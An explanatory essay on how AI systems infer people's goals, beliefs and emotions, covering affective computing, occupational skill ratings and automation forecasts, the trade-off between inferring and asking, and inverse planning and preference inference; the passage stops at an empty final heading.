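# How AI systems recognise and predict human goals and emotions

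## Goals, emotions and the prediction of behaviour

People spend much of each day working out what others want, believe and feel, mostly to predict what they will do next. AI systems now make similar inferences. A tutoring program may slow down when a pupil seems frustrated. A customer-service assistant may judge from one sentence that a caller is about to leave for a competitor, and a chatbot may adjust its explanation to what the user seems to know already. Computer scientists took most of their vocabulary for these inferences from psychology and philosophy. Nearly all the terms are everyday words, which makes them easy to confuse with one another.

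### The basic terms

A mental state is a belief, goal, intention or emotion that someone attributes to a person but cannot observe directly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory*, attributing a mental state means attributing both an attitude and a content. A customer who believes her refund has failed and one who fears it has failed have different attitudes to the same content, so the first will probably complain, while the second will probably check her bank account.

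A belief is whatever a person takes to be true. Unlike knowledge, a belief can be false. For example, a person may go to a shop because they believe it is open when it is shut.

A goal is an outcome that a person is trying to bring about. An intention is a course of action that the person has chosen to reach a goal. Writers often merge the two, but a forecaster needs to distinguish them. Someone whose goal is to get her money back might phone again, write to a regulator or ask her bank to reverse the charge, and a forecaster would have to know her intention to predict which she will do next.

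Emotion is harder to define. Here it means a fairly brief reaction, pleasant or unpleasant, usually to something in particular, such as anger at a delay. In *Affective Computing*, a 1995 report from the MIT Media Laboratory, Rosalind Picard declined to define emotions but distinguished three things that people tend to confuse. The emotional state is the condition a person is in, and the emotional experience is the part of that state the person consciously perceives. The emotional expression, the only one of the three that other people can observe, is whatever the person reveals, willingly or not, through face, voice, posture or words.

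People may hide what they feel or show emotions they don't feel. A polite customer may be furious, and another may feign anger to get faster service. Picard cites some patients with paralysis on one side of the face who can raise only half the mouth when a doctor asks for a smile, but who smile on both sides at a good joke. This suggests that deliberate and felt expressions use different nerve pathways. How much an observer can safely infer from a face remains in dispute.

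Moods last longer than emotions, tend to be milder and need not be about anything, but they still affect how people interpret things. In *Affective Computing*, Picard (1997) describes experiments in which people hurriedly wrote down words they heard. Happy people tended to write "presents" rather than "presence", and sad people "banned" rather than "band". A customer in a bad mood may likewise interpret a neutral reply as dismissive.

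Recognising a state is also different from sharing it. According to Picard, human empathy includes experiencing another person's emotion as one's own. A confidence trickster can recognise a victim's fear without feeling afraid, and software can label a message "angry" whether or not it has feelings.

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute mental states to others and to use them to explain and predict what they do. Premack and Woodruff (1978) called this system of inferences a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly and because the system yields predictions. The name has stuck, although the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory of Mind* objects that it assumes people use a theory, when they may instead understand each other by using their own minds as a model of someone else's. *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) surveys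 how researchers test and improve the ability in AI systems. It defines the ability broadly, to cover beliefs, intentions, emotions, desires, knowledge, perceptions and the grasp of non-literal speech, of which researchers have studied beliefs the most.

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text and then usually goes through further training to act as an assistant. A user model is the information a system holds about its user, either as a written profile ("prefers email, two earlier complaints") or as a pattern inside a neural network. Theory of mind is a general ability, whereas a user model concerns one person and may contain only a postcode and a purchase history, with nothing about that person's mental states. Whether a language model forms a user model as it processes a conversation is an empirical question.

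### From a message to a reply

Suppose a customer types "this is the third time I have called" into a company's support chat. A competent human agent would infer more from this than the number of calls, and a system must complete four steps to respond as well as that agent.

The system first takes in the caller's words and perhaps the record of her earlier calls. Errors can occur at this stage, before it infers anything about her goals or emotions. If she made those calls from a different phone number, the company's records may show her as a new customer, and even faultless reasoning will then start from a wrong fact.

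Next the system infers the caller's state. Assigning an emotion to her from such signals is called emotion recognition, and working out what she wants is called goal inference. She appears to be frustrated, to believe the earlier calls achieved nothing and to want the fault fixed for good. But the same words could also come from a calm customer who is supplying useful background, or from one whose first two calls were about something else, so the system can get every word right and still infer the wrong state.

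The third step is behaviour prediction, which means forecasting what a person or group will do, with or without attributing mental states to them. For example, the system might predict that an angry customer will cancel unless the conversation resolves her complaint. It can be right about her anger but wrong about what she will do, since she may well stay if she has a year left on her contract. Conversely, a polite customer may already have signed up with another company.

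Finally, the system chooses a reply. Even if it has correctly inferred that the customer is frustrated and close to leaving, it can still reply badly, for example by apologising at length and starting the checklist again. A better reply might skip the standard questions, state what the earlier calls established and pass her to someone with the authority to fix the fault. Predicting that she may leave also doesn't determine whose interests the reply should serve. A discount may benefit the company by stopping her from cancelling, without fixing the fault.

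Picard (2005), in *Emotional Intelligence in Agents and Interactive Computers*, made a similar separation with a story about a character who barges into a busy person's office and offers useless advice. He fails to notice the person's annoyance and, as a separate fault, fails to respond appropriately once it is plain, leaving with a wink and a little dance. In her 1997 book, Picard adds that people tend to repeat a message until they see a sign that it has got through, and she suspects this is why computer users keep clicking on a button that does nothing. "This is the third time" may be such a repetition. If so, an acknowledgement is part of what the customer wants, and a cheerful "I understand!" would hardly count as one.

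Errors accumulate along the chain. If each of the four steps were correct 90% of the time, and the errors were independent, all four would be correct only about 66% of the time. A suitable reply is weak evidence that the earlier steps were correct, because a system that apologises to every user will sometimes do so when an apology is appropriate.

### Two ways of predicting a person

The third step can be done in two different ways, which Borg (2018) illustrates with an example in *On Deflationary Accounts of Human Action Understanding*. Jill is in running clothes, red in the face and out of breath, and is filling a glass at the tap. One observer infers that she is thirsty and wants a drink, and so predicts that she will drink the water. Another has often seen people in that condition fill glasses and then drink from them, and makes the same prediction without considering whether she is thirsty.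 The second method, which philosophers call behaviour-reading, relies on learnt statistical regularities. Jill's case cannot show which method an observer used, because both lead to the same correct prediction.

A company with millions of old chat logs might find that customers who mention a third call cancel more often than others. It could act on that pattern without representing anyone's anger, and this may be enough if future customers behave like those in the logs.

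The methods give different predictions when a person acts on a mistaken belief. Suppose the company paid the refund this morning but sent the notice to an email address the customer no longer uses. In the logs, customers whose refunds have gone through rarely take the matter further, so a rule based only on the state of the account predicts that she won't either. An agent who sees that she still believes the money is missing predicts that she will ask her bank to reverse the charge. The agent also sees that telling her the money has arrived would be an easy way to prevent this.

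Given enough logs, a behaviour-reading system could learn that customers whose notices bounce tend to dispute charges, without attributing any beliefs to them. Attributing beliefs therefore has a clear advantage only in cases that past data do not cover, but there the advantage can be large. Suppose a customer could come to think wrongly that she is unpaid in five ways, such as through a bounced email, an out-of-date web page or a mistaken agent, and might then take any of four actions. A pure behaviour-reader has to learn up to twenty separate links between causes and actions. A system that predicts from the belief needs nine, five from the causes to the belief and four from the belief to the actions. When a sixth cause of the same mistake turns up, that system has already learned what customers who hold the belief tend to do.

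Borg thinks that people typically use both methods, and that they can read behaviour successfully only when they already attribute mental states to others. In 1978, Premack and Woodruff proposed that people's expectations come from association in highly familiar situations and from theory in novel ones.

Their evidence came from Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee. They showed her thirty-second videotapes of a man struggling with a problem, such as bananas out of reach overhead, and froze the last five seconds. She then chose between two photographs, one of which showed a solution. She chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials, and all three errors were on one problem, involving a box weighed down with cement blocks. She later matched a key to a man struggling in a locked cage, and a lit wick to a man shivering beside a dead heater.

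Premack and Woodruff conceded that the first result fit several interpretations. Sarah might have attributed a purpose and some knowledge to the man, merely completed a familiar sequence, or picked what she would do in his place, which they called the empathy view. They tested the empathy view by changing the actor. With her favourite trainer in the videotape, she chose the good outcome eight times out of eight. With a man she showed no affection for, she chose it twice out of eight, and otherwise picked photographs of failures and mishaps, such as the man lying on the floor under the cement blocks. This counts against the empathy view, because her own solution to the problem would not depend on who was facing it. The experiment does little to rule out association, and it tested only one animal.

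The paper had its largest effect through an objection to it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Social Cognition* (2024) recounts, the philosophers Daniel Dennett, Jonathan Bennett and Gilbert Harman each pointed out that an animal that shares another's view of the facts can predict the other's behaviour from its own knowledge, without attributing any mental state to it. A convincing test therefore requires predicting the behaviour of someone with a false belief. This idea led to the false-belief test, which psychologists now routinely give to children and AI researchers to language models. Thirty years after the paper, Call and Tomasello (2008) judged the evidence solid that chimpanzees understand others' goals, perceptions and knowledge, but found no evidence that they understand false beliefs. Later eye-tracking studies of apes offer tentative evidence that they do. Even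 when a subject passes, it can be unclear how, because simple neural networks have passed some non-verbal versions of the test while lacking much of the mental machinery that people and animals supposedly share.

### Affective computing

Work on emotion in computers began separately. In *Affective Computing*, Picard (2010) recalls reading a newspaper article about the inventor Manfred Clynes, who had built a machine that measured emotion from the pressure of a finger on a button. In a 1995 report, she named the field and defined it as "computing that relates to, arises from, or influences emotions". In her 1997 book, she changed "influences" to "deliberately influences".

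Picard was careful about what recognition could mean. A computer would measure outward behaviour that corresponds, with high probability, to an underlying emotion. One of the models she proposed, a hidden Markov model, puts this into mathematics. The person is always in one of a few states that nobody can observe, say interest, distress or joy. Each moment's state depends on the one before, and each state makes some signals, such as a certain tone of voice, likelier than others. For states s and signals o over a stretch of time t = 1, 2, 3 and so on, the model scores any proposed sequence of states by multiplying, across all the moments,

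P(s at t | s at t−1) × P(o at t | s at t),

with a starting probability in place of the first factor at t = 1. An algorithm then finds the sequence with the highest score. A single flat-sounding sentence might fit distress slightly better than interest, but if the person sounded interested just before and just after, and sudden switches are rare, the model keeps "interest" throughout. Picard suggested training such models on one individual at a time, which avoids having to assume that everybody expresses anger alike.

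A system can predict emotions from a person's situation as well as from signals. Picard imagines a computer that receives the winning lottery number, has a record that its owner played it this week and predicts that the owner will be elated. The owner then walks in looking distraught, perhaps because the ticket is lost, and the computer has to correct its prediction.

Picard's main example was a computer piano teacher, which follows the same four steps as the support chat. The teacher detects the pupil's playing and facial expression, infers frustration, predicts that the pupil will give up (good human teachers, she notes, know that frustration usually comes before quitting) and responds by slowing down and offering encouragement. In the 1997 version, she restricted the last step. The teacher should not always try to make the pupil happy, or make the lesson easier whenever the pupil is upset,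 because its purpose is to help the pupil learn.

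## Why some jobs require reading other people

In Picard's example, a piano teacher has to notice when a pupil is frustrated in order to choose the right next exercise. A piano tuner can ignore the pupil's feelings. Most occupations include both kinds of task, so it makes more sense to ask which tasks require inferring someone's mental state than which jobs do.

The argument that some tasks require one has two premises and a conclusion:

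1. In some tasks, the best action depends on what another person wants, believes or feels.
2. The person has not fully stated this, and nobody can observe it directly.
3. So whoever does the task must infer it or ask.

The conclusion is slightly too strong, because a worker can also ignore the person's state and do whatever suits most people, as a post office does when it hands everyone the same form. The premises support a weaker conclusion, that to do better than such a fixed rule, a worker, human or machine, must either infer something about the person or ask them. This leaves open how the inference works, and reading behaviour may sometimes be enough.

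### Five jobs

A negotiator buying a house wants to know the lowest price the seller would accept. If the asking price is £300,000 and the seller would take £280,000, anything she pays above £280,000 is money she could have kept. The seller has good reason to hide or misstate that figure, so the negotiator gains little by asking. She has to rely on indirect evidence, such as how long the house has been on the market and how quickly the seller answered her last offer. It also helps to find out why the seller is moving. Someone who has to leave by June may accept a lower price in return for an early completion date, and will probably talk more freely about the date than about the price.

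Two patients on a surgical ward may both tell a nurse that they are fine, when one is comfortable and the other is in pain but doesn't want to be a nuisance. Nurses ask patients how they feel and usually get a useful answer, but some patients are sedated, confused or too young to talk, and others say what they think the nurse wants to hear. Much of a nurse's work doesn't require reading people, though. The correct dose of an antibiotic, for example, depends on things like the infection and how well the patient's kidneys work.

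A teacher often has to work out what a pupil is thinking because the pupil may be unable to describe it. Suppose a pupil writes that 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5. If she was careless, a reminder to check her work is enough. If she believes that you add fractions by adding the tops and then the bottoms, she will check, apply the same rule and get 2/5 again. She can't report the mistake because she thinks the rule is correct. A good teacher might ask her for 1/2 + 1/2. If she answers 2/4, which is only a half, the teacher can see what rule she is using, and she may see it too.

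A driver approaching a crossing sees a man standing at the kerb, who may intend to cross or may be waiting for a friend. The driver has no time to talk to him, but can slow down, wave him across and see how he responds. The driver can also simply stop. Stopping wastes a few seconds if the man is waiting for a friend, but driving on could kill him if he steps out. When one action is nearly the best in every case, the driver needs to know much less about what the other person intends.

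A client who asks a programmer to "make the report page faster" may mean that the page takes too long to load, or that she has to click through six menus to reach the one number she needs. Reducing the loading time wouldn't solve the second problem. The programmer can settle this with a one-line question, and the client has every reason to answer truthfully. If she hasn't decided what she wants, the task is harder because there is no goal to infer yet, and the programmer may do better to build a rough version that helps her form one.

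The first premise holds to some extent in all five jobs, though only weakly for the driver. The jobs differ more in how well asking works. It works best for the programmer and worst for the negotiator.

### How occupational data measure the skill

Labour economists often take their information about what jobs require from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that covers about 900 occupations. It lists 35 skills, one of which is social perceptiveness. The definition in O*NET's *Social Perceptiveness* is "being aware of others' reactions and understanding why they react as they do". Three examples illustrate different levels of the skill:

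- noticing that customers are angry because they have waited too long
- being aware of how a coworker's promotion will affect a work group
- counselling patients who are depressed during a crisis

The examples differ in what they require as well as in difficulty. The customers' anger is visible and has an obvious cause. The promotion requires predicting how several people will react, perhaps before any of them knows about it. Counselling also requires choosing a response, and someone who understands a patient perfectly may still not know what to say.

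For each occupation, eight occupational analysts rate how important each skill is, from 1 to 5, and how much proficiency the job requires, from 0 to 7. O*NET reports the averages. Social perceptiveness, for example, may be very important to both a receptionist and a psychiatrist, but the psychiatrist needs more of it. According to Singulariki's *Social Perceptiveness*, a third-party tabulation of the data, the skill scores at least 3 for importance in 576 of 894 occupations, or nearly two thirds. Even programming involves some related work. O*NET's *Software Developers* gives a score of 46 out of 100 for training and teaching others, which includes identifying what other people need to learn.

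These ratings are judgements about what a job needs, and they don't measure how accurately workers read others. They can also be out of date. Cantarella, Molinari and Strozzi (2026) used O*NET in *Becoming The Man Without Qualities* to study how job requirements changed between 2011 and 2025. They had to exclude occupations that had not been updated since 2013, and they averaged the scores within each year partly because some updates were erratic.

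Connecting the ratings to what AI can do is harder still. Cantarella and colleagues tried two methods. In the first, they matched AI benchmarks to O*NET's capabilities by the similarity of their written descriptions, then gave each capability the scores AI models had achieved on the matching benchmarks. Active listening was among the five capabilities most exposed to AI, out of roughly 120. In the second, they counted AI-related publications that mentioned terms connected with each capability, and negotiation was among the five least exposed. Good negotiators spend much of their time listening, so the contrast probably comes more from the methods than from any real difference in what AI can do in the two areas.

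### Frey and Osborne's forecast

In 2013, the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne used O*NET to estimate which jobs computers could take over. They identified social intelligence as one of three bottlenecks to automation, along with creative intelligence and the ability to recognise and handle objects in cluttered places. They argued that computers could reproduce some aspects of social interaction but struggled to recognise natural emotion in real time, and struggled even more to respond to it intelligently. They therefore expected work that depends on negotiation, persuasion or care to stay largely with people for another decade or two.

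For "The Future of Employment" (2013), Frey and Osborne labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not. They then trained a classifier on nine O*NET variables, four of them social, including social perceptiveness, and applied it to 702 occupations. About 47% of US employment fell into their high-risk group, with an estimated probability of automation of 0.7 or more. The classifier reproduced the hand labels well, which shows that the labels were consistent, but they could still have been consistently wrong about what machines would be able to do.

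In *Rethinking Automation Risk*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026) compared Frey and Osborne's risk scores for 70 occupations with changes in US employment between 2019 and 2024. On average, employment rose by 8% in the low-risk occupations and fell by 6% in the moderate-risk ones and 3% in the high-risk ones.

The forecast therefore separated the safest group from the rest, but did not rank the other two correctly. This result is fragile because the averages count every occupation equally, however few people work in it. The high-risk group includes fashion and other models, whose employment rose by 131%. Without them, employment in the group would have fallen by an average of about 6%, the same as in the moderate-risk group.

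The results reveal little about social intelligence. Employment of telemarketers, who persuade strangers for a living, fell by 51%, but Frey and Osborne had given them an automation risk of 0.99 because they thought telemarketing needs little social intelligence. They gave customer service representatives and personal financial advisers similar scores, 0.55 and 0.58, yet employment fell by 7% for the representatives and rose by 29% for the advisers. The sample contained no nurses or schoolteachers. Broady and colleagues had started from the 80 occupations in which Microsoft's AI assistant Copilot was most or least applicable, which is a poor way to sample caring and teaching jobs. The period also includes the pandemic, and the researchers don't claim that automation caused any of the changes.

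They argue that the social bottleneck has narrowed since 2013. As evidence, they cite a 2025 study in which several language models averaged 82% on tests of emotional intelligence, compared with about 56% for people. They also cite a study in which ChatGPT's answers to medical questions offered less hope and reassurance than human answers did. However, a written test usually supplies the relevant facts in the question, while a nurse has to notice them during other work, even when a patient says she is fine.

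### The OECD's scale

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published a more direct comparison of AI with human abilities in June 2025. It has nine five-level scales, one of which covers social interaction. For that scale, experts assess a system's embodiment, its memory of past encounters and its sense of identity. They also assess how well it communicates, deals with emotions, perceives social cues and solves social problems.

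| Level | What a system at this level can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Give scripted responses to basic cues | Detecting that someone is present |
| 2 | Detect emotions from tone and context, remember past events and adapt slightly | Recognising individuals |
| 3 | Interpret body language and infer what people intend | Taking turns at a road junction |
| 4 | Understand motives, and how strong emotions are and how they affect behaviour | Noticing that a student has lost interest |
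| 5 | Infer the behaviour and intentions of groups precisely, and adapt to any social setting | Describing a scene from someone else's perspective |

On this scale, the driver's task is at level 3 and one of the teacher's tasks is at level 4. The OECD tentatively puts another teaching task, adapting methods and materials to students' needs and interests, at level 5.

The experts put GPT-4o, a language model then used in ChatGPT, at level 2. According to the OECD, a system must show most of a level's abilities "consistently and reliably" to reach that level. GPT-4o had a strong social memory, but it had no body, no sense of identity and limited social perception. Sony's robot dog AIBO also reached level 2. It has a body, a basic identity and basic perception, but it is worse than ChatGPT at solving social problems.

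A system's level on this scale is therefore a poor measure of how well it reads people. A chatbot could infer every user's goals correctly and still be rated lower for having no body, even though a body matters little to someone who wants help with a refund by text.

The OECD report also states that "AI lacks theory of mind" and so cannot infer social intentions. This is a much stronger claim than the rating, and researchers who test language models dispute it. It also fits poorly with the report's problem-solving scale, where the experts credit some interactive systems with basic social reasoning.

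The ratings are old by the standards of the field. They describe AI as of November 2024, and OpenAI released the rated model, GPT-4o, in May of that year, so it was more than two and a half years old by December 2026. A technical report followed in November 2025, and the summary in the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *OECD AI Capability Indicators Technical Report* still describes AI as lagging in social intelligence. But the technical report mainly documents the methods behind the existing scales, and the OECD left the AI agents released in 2025 to its next edition. As of June 2026, the OECD's project page, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*, showed no newer rating for social interaction. Level 2 is best read as a historical result that may or may not hold for current models.

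### The capability gap index

The OECD (2026) used the scales to build an AI Capability Gap index. For each occupation, the index compares the levels the work requires with the levels AI has reached in the nine domains, including language, creativity, vision and robotics. If a job requires level 5 in social interaction and AI is at level 2, the gap in that domain is three levels. A lower total means AI is closer to having all the abilities the job needs.

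InvestmentNews' *OECD maps AI’s biggest job risks* (2026) reports these values for groups of occupations:

| Occupations | Gap index |
|---|---|
| Office and administrative support | 0.8 |
| Production | 2.0 |
| Food preparation and serving | 2.5 |
| Sales | 2.6 |
| Legal | 5.8 |
| Educational instruction | 5.8 |
| Community and social service | 6.4 |

The ranking only partly supports the idea that jobs which involve reading people are the hardest for AI. If the index is a plain sum of the gaps, social interaction can contribute at most three of the 6.4 points for community and social service, because the scale stops at 5 and AI is at 2, so the rest must come from other domains, such as problem solving. Sales also scores fairly low for work that can involve so much persuasion, perhaps because the group includes cashiers and rental clerks as well as people who negotiate large contracts.

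The OECD presents the index as a measure of exposure, not a forecast of job losses, which also depend on cost, regulation and how quickly organisations adopt AI. InvestmentNews adds that if AI's cognitive abilities advanced by one level, jobs in computing, mathematics, business and finance would also become highly exposed. No newer ratings have been published, so the index presumably compares jobs with the AI of late 2024, and some of that advance may already have happened.

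### When to infer and when to ask

A machine doesn't have to match a human worker's social abilities if it can get the same information more easily. Suppose a customer messages a support system about a broken kettle. The company knows from past cases that 60% of these customers want a refund and 40% want a repair. The right response is worth 10 and the wrong one is worth 0.

If the system always offers a refund, it earns 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. If it infers what each customer wants and is right 80% of the time, it earns 8 on average. If it asks, it always gives the right response and earns 10, but the delay and annoyance reduce that by 1, to 9. The system should therefore ask, even though its inferences are much better than guessing. Inference would be the better choice only if it were right more than 90% of the time.

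More generally, let V be the value of the right response, c the cost of asking and a the accuracy of the inference. Inferring beats asking when

a × V > V − c, or equivalently a > 1 − c/V.

If the penalty for asking were 3 instead of 1, the threshold would fall to 70%, so the system with 80% accuracy should act without asking. A system that is right less than 60% of the time does worse than one that offers everybody a refund.

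The accuracy threshold rises when mistakes do damage. Suppose the right response is still worth 10 but a wrong one is worth −20, as it might be if a nurse mistook a patient's pain for anxiety. Inferring with 80% accuracy then has an expected value of only 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4, and accuracy would have to exceed about 97% to do better than asking a question, which reduces the value by 1.

So far, the example assumes that people answer truthfully and know what they want. If only 85% of the answers were correct, asking would earn 8.5 − 1 = 7.5, which is less than the 8 from inference. The negotiator can't rely on the seller's answers because the seller gains by misleading her. The teacher has a similar problem, since a pupil who says she understands may be wrong.

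The system can do better still by asking only when it is unsure. Suppose its inferences are 95% accurate for the half of customers whose messages are clear and 65% accurate for the rest, which again averages 80%. It earns 9.5 by acting on the clear messages and 9 by asking about the others. The average is 9.25, which is better than asking everyone. But this works only if the system can tell which messages are clear. An overconfident system would act on unclear messages when it most needed to ask.

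### Redesigning the task

Employers can also change a task so that nobody has to infer anything. A returns page with one button for a refund and another for a repair lets customers state what they want with a click. If the right choice is worth 10, the wrong one is worth 0 and a click subtracts 0.1, asking yields 9.9, and inference would have to be more than 99% accurate to do better. Fixed prices spare shop assistants from haggling, and traffic lights remove much of the guesswork about who will go first. Companies have similarly put bar codes on warehouse floors so that robots can locate themselves without recognising their surroundings.

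This objection is largely right for routine transactions. It also points to a weakness in O*NET's ratings, which describe jobs as employers have arranged them for human workers. A machine that does a redesigned version of a job may need far less social perceptiveness than the rating suggests.

But somebody has to decide what the buttons should offer, which requires guessing what customers are likely to want. A customer who wants an apology or a different kettle will find no button for it. In some tasks, the person's state is also what the worker is trying to change. A form is enough to record that a patient is afraid, but a nurse trying to reduce that fear has to keep checking whether her comforting is working.

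Asking has other limits that the kettle example leaves out. If each question subtracts 1, ten questions would use up the whole value of the right response, so a programmer who asks about every detail of a request may save the client no time. A question can also change the situation. Asking a customer whether she is angry may annoy her, and a buyer who asks about an early completion date reveals something about her own plans.

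Some clients will want a human being however well a machine can read them. A grieving man may want to talk to someone who has also lost a parent, and better emotion recognition would not give him that. The person he talks to still has to work out what he is feeling, so his preference doesn't refute the argument about inference. But preferences like his mean that we can't predict what will happen to a job from AI's abilities alone. In the OECD's description of how to explore the future of particular tasks, the first question for people in the occupation is whether society wants AI to do the task at all. The answer may vary within a single job. For example, a patient might want a nurse to give her bad news but prefer to report how much she drinks on a screen.

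## Inferring goals from what people do and ask

Planning means starting from a goal and choosing actions that will achieve it. An observer can reason backwards from the actions to infer the goal, by asking which goal would have led a fairly sensible person to act that way. A man who hurries to a bus stop two minutes before a bus is due probably wants to catch it, because few other goals would give him a reason to hurry there.

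Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed that people understand one another in this way. Their observer expects others to plan "approximately rationally" to achieve their goals, given what they believe, and works back from actions to mental states with Bayes' rule:

P(goal | action) ∝ P(action | goal) × P(goal)

The last term is the prior, which is how likely the goal seemed before the person did anything. The middle term is how likely the action would be if the person had that goal. To calculate it, the observer needs a theory of how people choose, and the usual one is the Boltzmann choice rule:

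P(action | goal) ∝ exp(β × value of the action for that goal)

Under this rule, people choose better actions more often than worse ones, so they make small mistakes more often than large ones. The number β describes how reliably they choose well. If β is 0, they choose at random, and if β is very large, they almost always take the best action.

Suppose a woman is standing in a corridor with the kitchen on her left and the front door on her right, and at first she is equally likely to be going to either. Each step left is worth 2 more than a step right if she wants the kitchen, and 2 less if she wants the door. With β = 1, she steps left with probability e² / (e² + 1) = 0.88 if she wants the kitchen and 0.12 if she wants the door. One step left therefore raises the probability that she wants the kitchen from 0.5 to 0.88, and a second raises it to 0.88² / (0.88² + 0.12²) = 0.98.

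| | After one step left | After two steps left |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| β = 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.69 |

With β = 0.2, the same steps are much weaker evidence of her goal, because someone who wants the door would often step left too. The prior also matters. If she goes to the kitchen on only one in ten of these occasions, a single step left with β = 1 raises the probability of A to just 0.45.

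The same method works for words, since saying something is also an action. To interpret "this is the third time I have called", a system can compare how likely a customer would be to write it if she wanted a permanent repair versus compensation.

### Adding beliefs

People act on what they believe, so an observer who considers only goals will misinterpret anyone who is mistaken. Suppose a man is equally likely to want a biscuit or an apple from the bowl on the table. He opens a kitchen cupboard that is empty because his flatmate finished the biscuits this morning. An observer who assumes the man knows the cupboard is empty learns nothing about which he wants, because opening it would help with neither goal.

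A better observer allows for the possibility that he doesn't know. Say there is an 80% chance that he thinks the biscuits are still there. He opens the cupboard 90% of the time if he both wants a biscuit and thinks there are some, and 10% of the time otherwise. If he wants a biscuit, the chance that he opens it is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. If he wants an apple, it is 0.1. Seeing him open it raises both the probability that he wants a biscuit, from 0.5 to 0.88, and the probability that he thinks the biscuits are there, from 0.80 to 0.95.

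### Related methods

Inverse planning resembles two other methods, plan recognition and inverse reinforcement learning. Plan recognition looks for goals that are logically consistent with a sequence of actions, often by comparing the actions with known plans. If someone fills a kettle and takes out a mug and a tea bag, the actions match the plan for making tea. This works well for routine tasks, but the method has to be extended to handle someone who makes a mistake or does something that fits no stored plan.

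Inverse reinforcement learning usually tries to infer a reward function, which assigns a number to every action in every situation, rather than a single goal. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) defined the problem as extracting a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior". For example, a system might learn from a hundred of a driver's journeys how much extra time she will spend to avoid a busy road. It could then plan a route for her in a city where she has never driven, which a system that only copied her turns could not do.

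Even if a person behaves optimally, their behaviour doesn't determine their reward function. A function that assigns zero reward to every action fits any behaviour, because it makes every action optimal. Ramachandran and Amir addressed this by combining the observed behaviour with prior knowledge to produce a probability distribution over reward functions, which brings the method close to Bayesian inverse planning.

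### Can behaviour reveal what someone wants?

People also make mistakes, which creates a deeper problem. Suppose Maya smokes after every meal. Here are three explanations:

- She is perfectly rational, and smoking after meals is exactly what she wants.
- She is perfectly anti-rational. She wants not to smoke, and always does the opposite of what would serve her goals.
- She is indifferent. She has no preferences, and would do the same things whatever she wanted.

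Most people would prefer a fourth explanation, that she wants to stop but gives in to a craving. All four predict the same behaviour, so watching her smoke for another year wouldn't show which is right.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turn this into a mathematical result. They model a person as a reward function, R, and a planner, p, which turns any reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R). Behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function, because for any behaviour there is a planner that produces it whatever the reward.

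The Boltzmann rule shows part of the problem. Since β × value equals (−β) × (−value), a person who wants something and has β = 1 behaves exactly like a person who wants to avoid it and has β = −1. In the corridor example, β = −1 would turn the probability of 0.88 for the kitchen into 0.12. The calculation assumed that β was positive, which no one could have inferred from her steps.

When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails here. They measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A program for the rational explanation needs a description of what Maya does and one short rule that she wants whatever she does. The anti-rational and indifferent explanations are about as short. A program for the sensible explanation has to specify how strong each of her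 biases is and when it applies. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much those people would pay for goods. A full account would have to explain why the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Even if someone found a sensible explanation, reversing both the planner and the reward function would give another of about the same length in which Maya wants the opposite.

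Some parts of this argument are more secure than others. A one-line proof shows that behaviour can't rule out any reward function. The theorem about simplicity depends on the programming language used to measure it, and is false in some contrived languages. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex than the degenerate ones, and support this with evidence that people disagree about what is rational, both across and within cultures.

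The result also doesn't make predictions less accurate, because all the explanations predict the same actions. A shop that only wants to know how many cigarettes Maya will buy can ignore it. But it matters to a system that acts for her and has to decide whether to buy her cigarettes or hide them. This is the situation in assistance games, designs in which an AI system has to learn a person's goal while helping to achieve it. Armstrong and Mindermann show that if the system can't rule out any reward function, then whatever it does, it may lose at least half as much value as in the worst possible case.

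One reply is that people infer each other's goals all the time, and often agree. Most of Maya's friends would say she wants to stop. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and conclude that people must share what they call normative assumptions, beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They suggest giving AI systems a small set of these assumptions and inferring the rest from data. This seems right to me, and it makes the result less alarming than it first appears.

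Every working method already relies on at least one such assumption, that people tend to act for their goals rather than against them.

Another reply is to ask Maya what she wants. This helps only if people mostly mean what they say, because her answers are also behaviour, and an anti-rational Maya would say the opposite of what she meant. That assumption is reasonable, though people's answers can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions. A third reply is that people are rational after all, because their biases are a sensible use of limited brainpower. Armstrong and Mindermann object that this is extremely difficult to work out in practice, and that it assumes people share evolution's goals.

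### Wrong assumptions about rationality

A generally reasonable assumption can still use the wrong numbers. If a system assumes that β is 1 when it is really 0.2, then after the woman takes two steps to the left, it assigns a 98% probability to her wanting the kitchen, when the correct figure is 69%. It will be wrong almost one time in three, rather than the one time in fifty that its estimate implies. If it treats both values of β as equally likely, its estimate is 87%, which is safer to act on.

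Systematic mistakes are worse than random ones, because more data doesn't correct them. Suppose Maya wants to stop smoking, and a system uses the Boltzmann rule with β = 1. If smoking a cigarette is worth 2 more than not smoking to someone who wants to smoke, and 2 less to someone who wants to stop, five cigarettes raise the probability the system assigns to her wanting to smoke from 50% to more than 99.99%. Owain Evans and colleagues, whose work Armstrong and Mindermann cite, found that repeated mistakes of this kind cause methods that assume only random error to infer the wrong preferences. They instead inferred people's preferences together with specific biases, such as giving too much weight to immediate rewards. This helps if the researcher has included the right biases. On several data sets, the Boltzmann rule still explains human behaviour better than perfect rationality does.

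### Goal inference with language models

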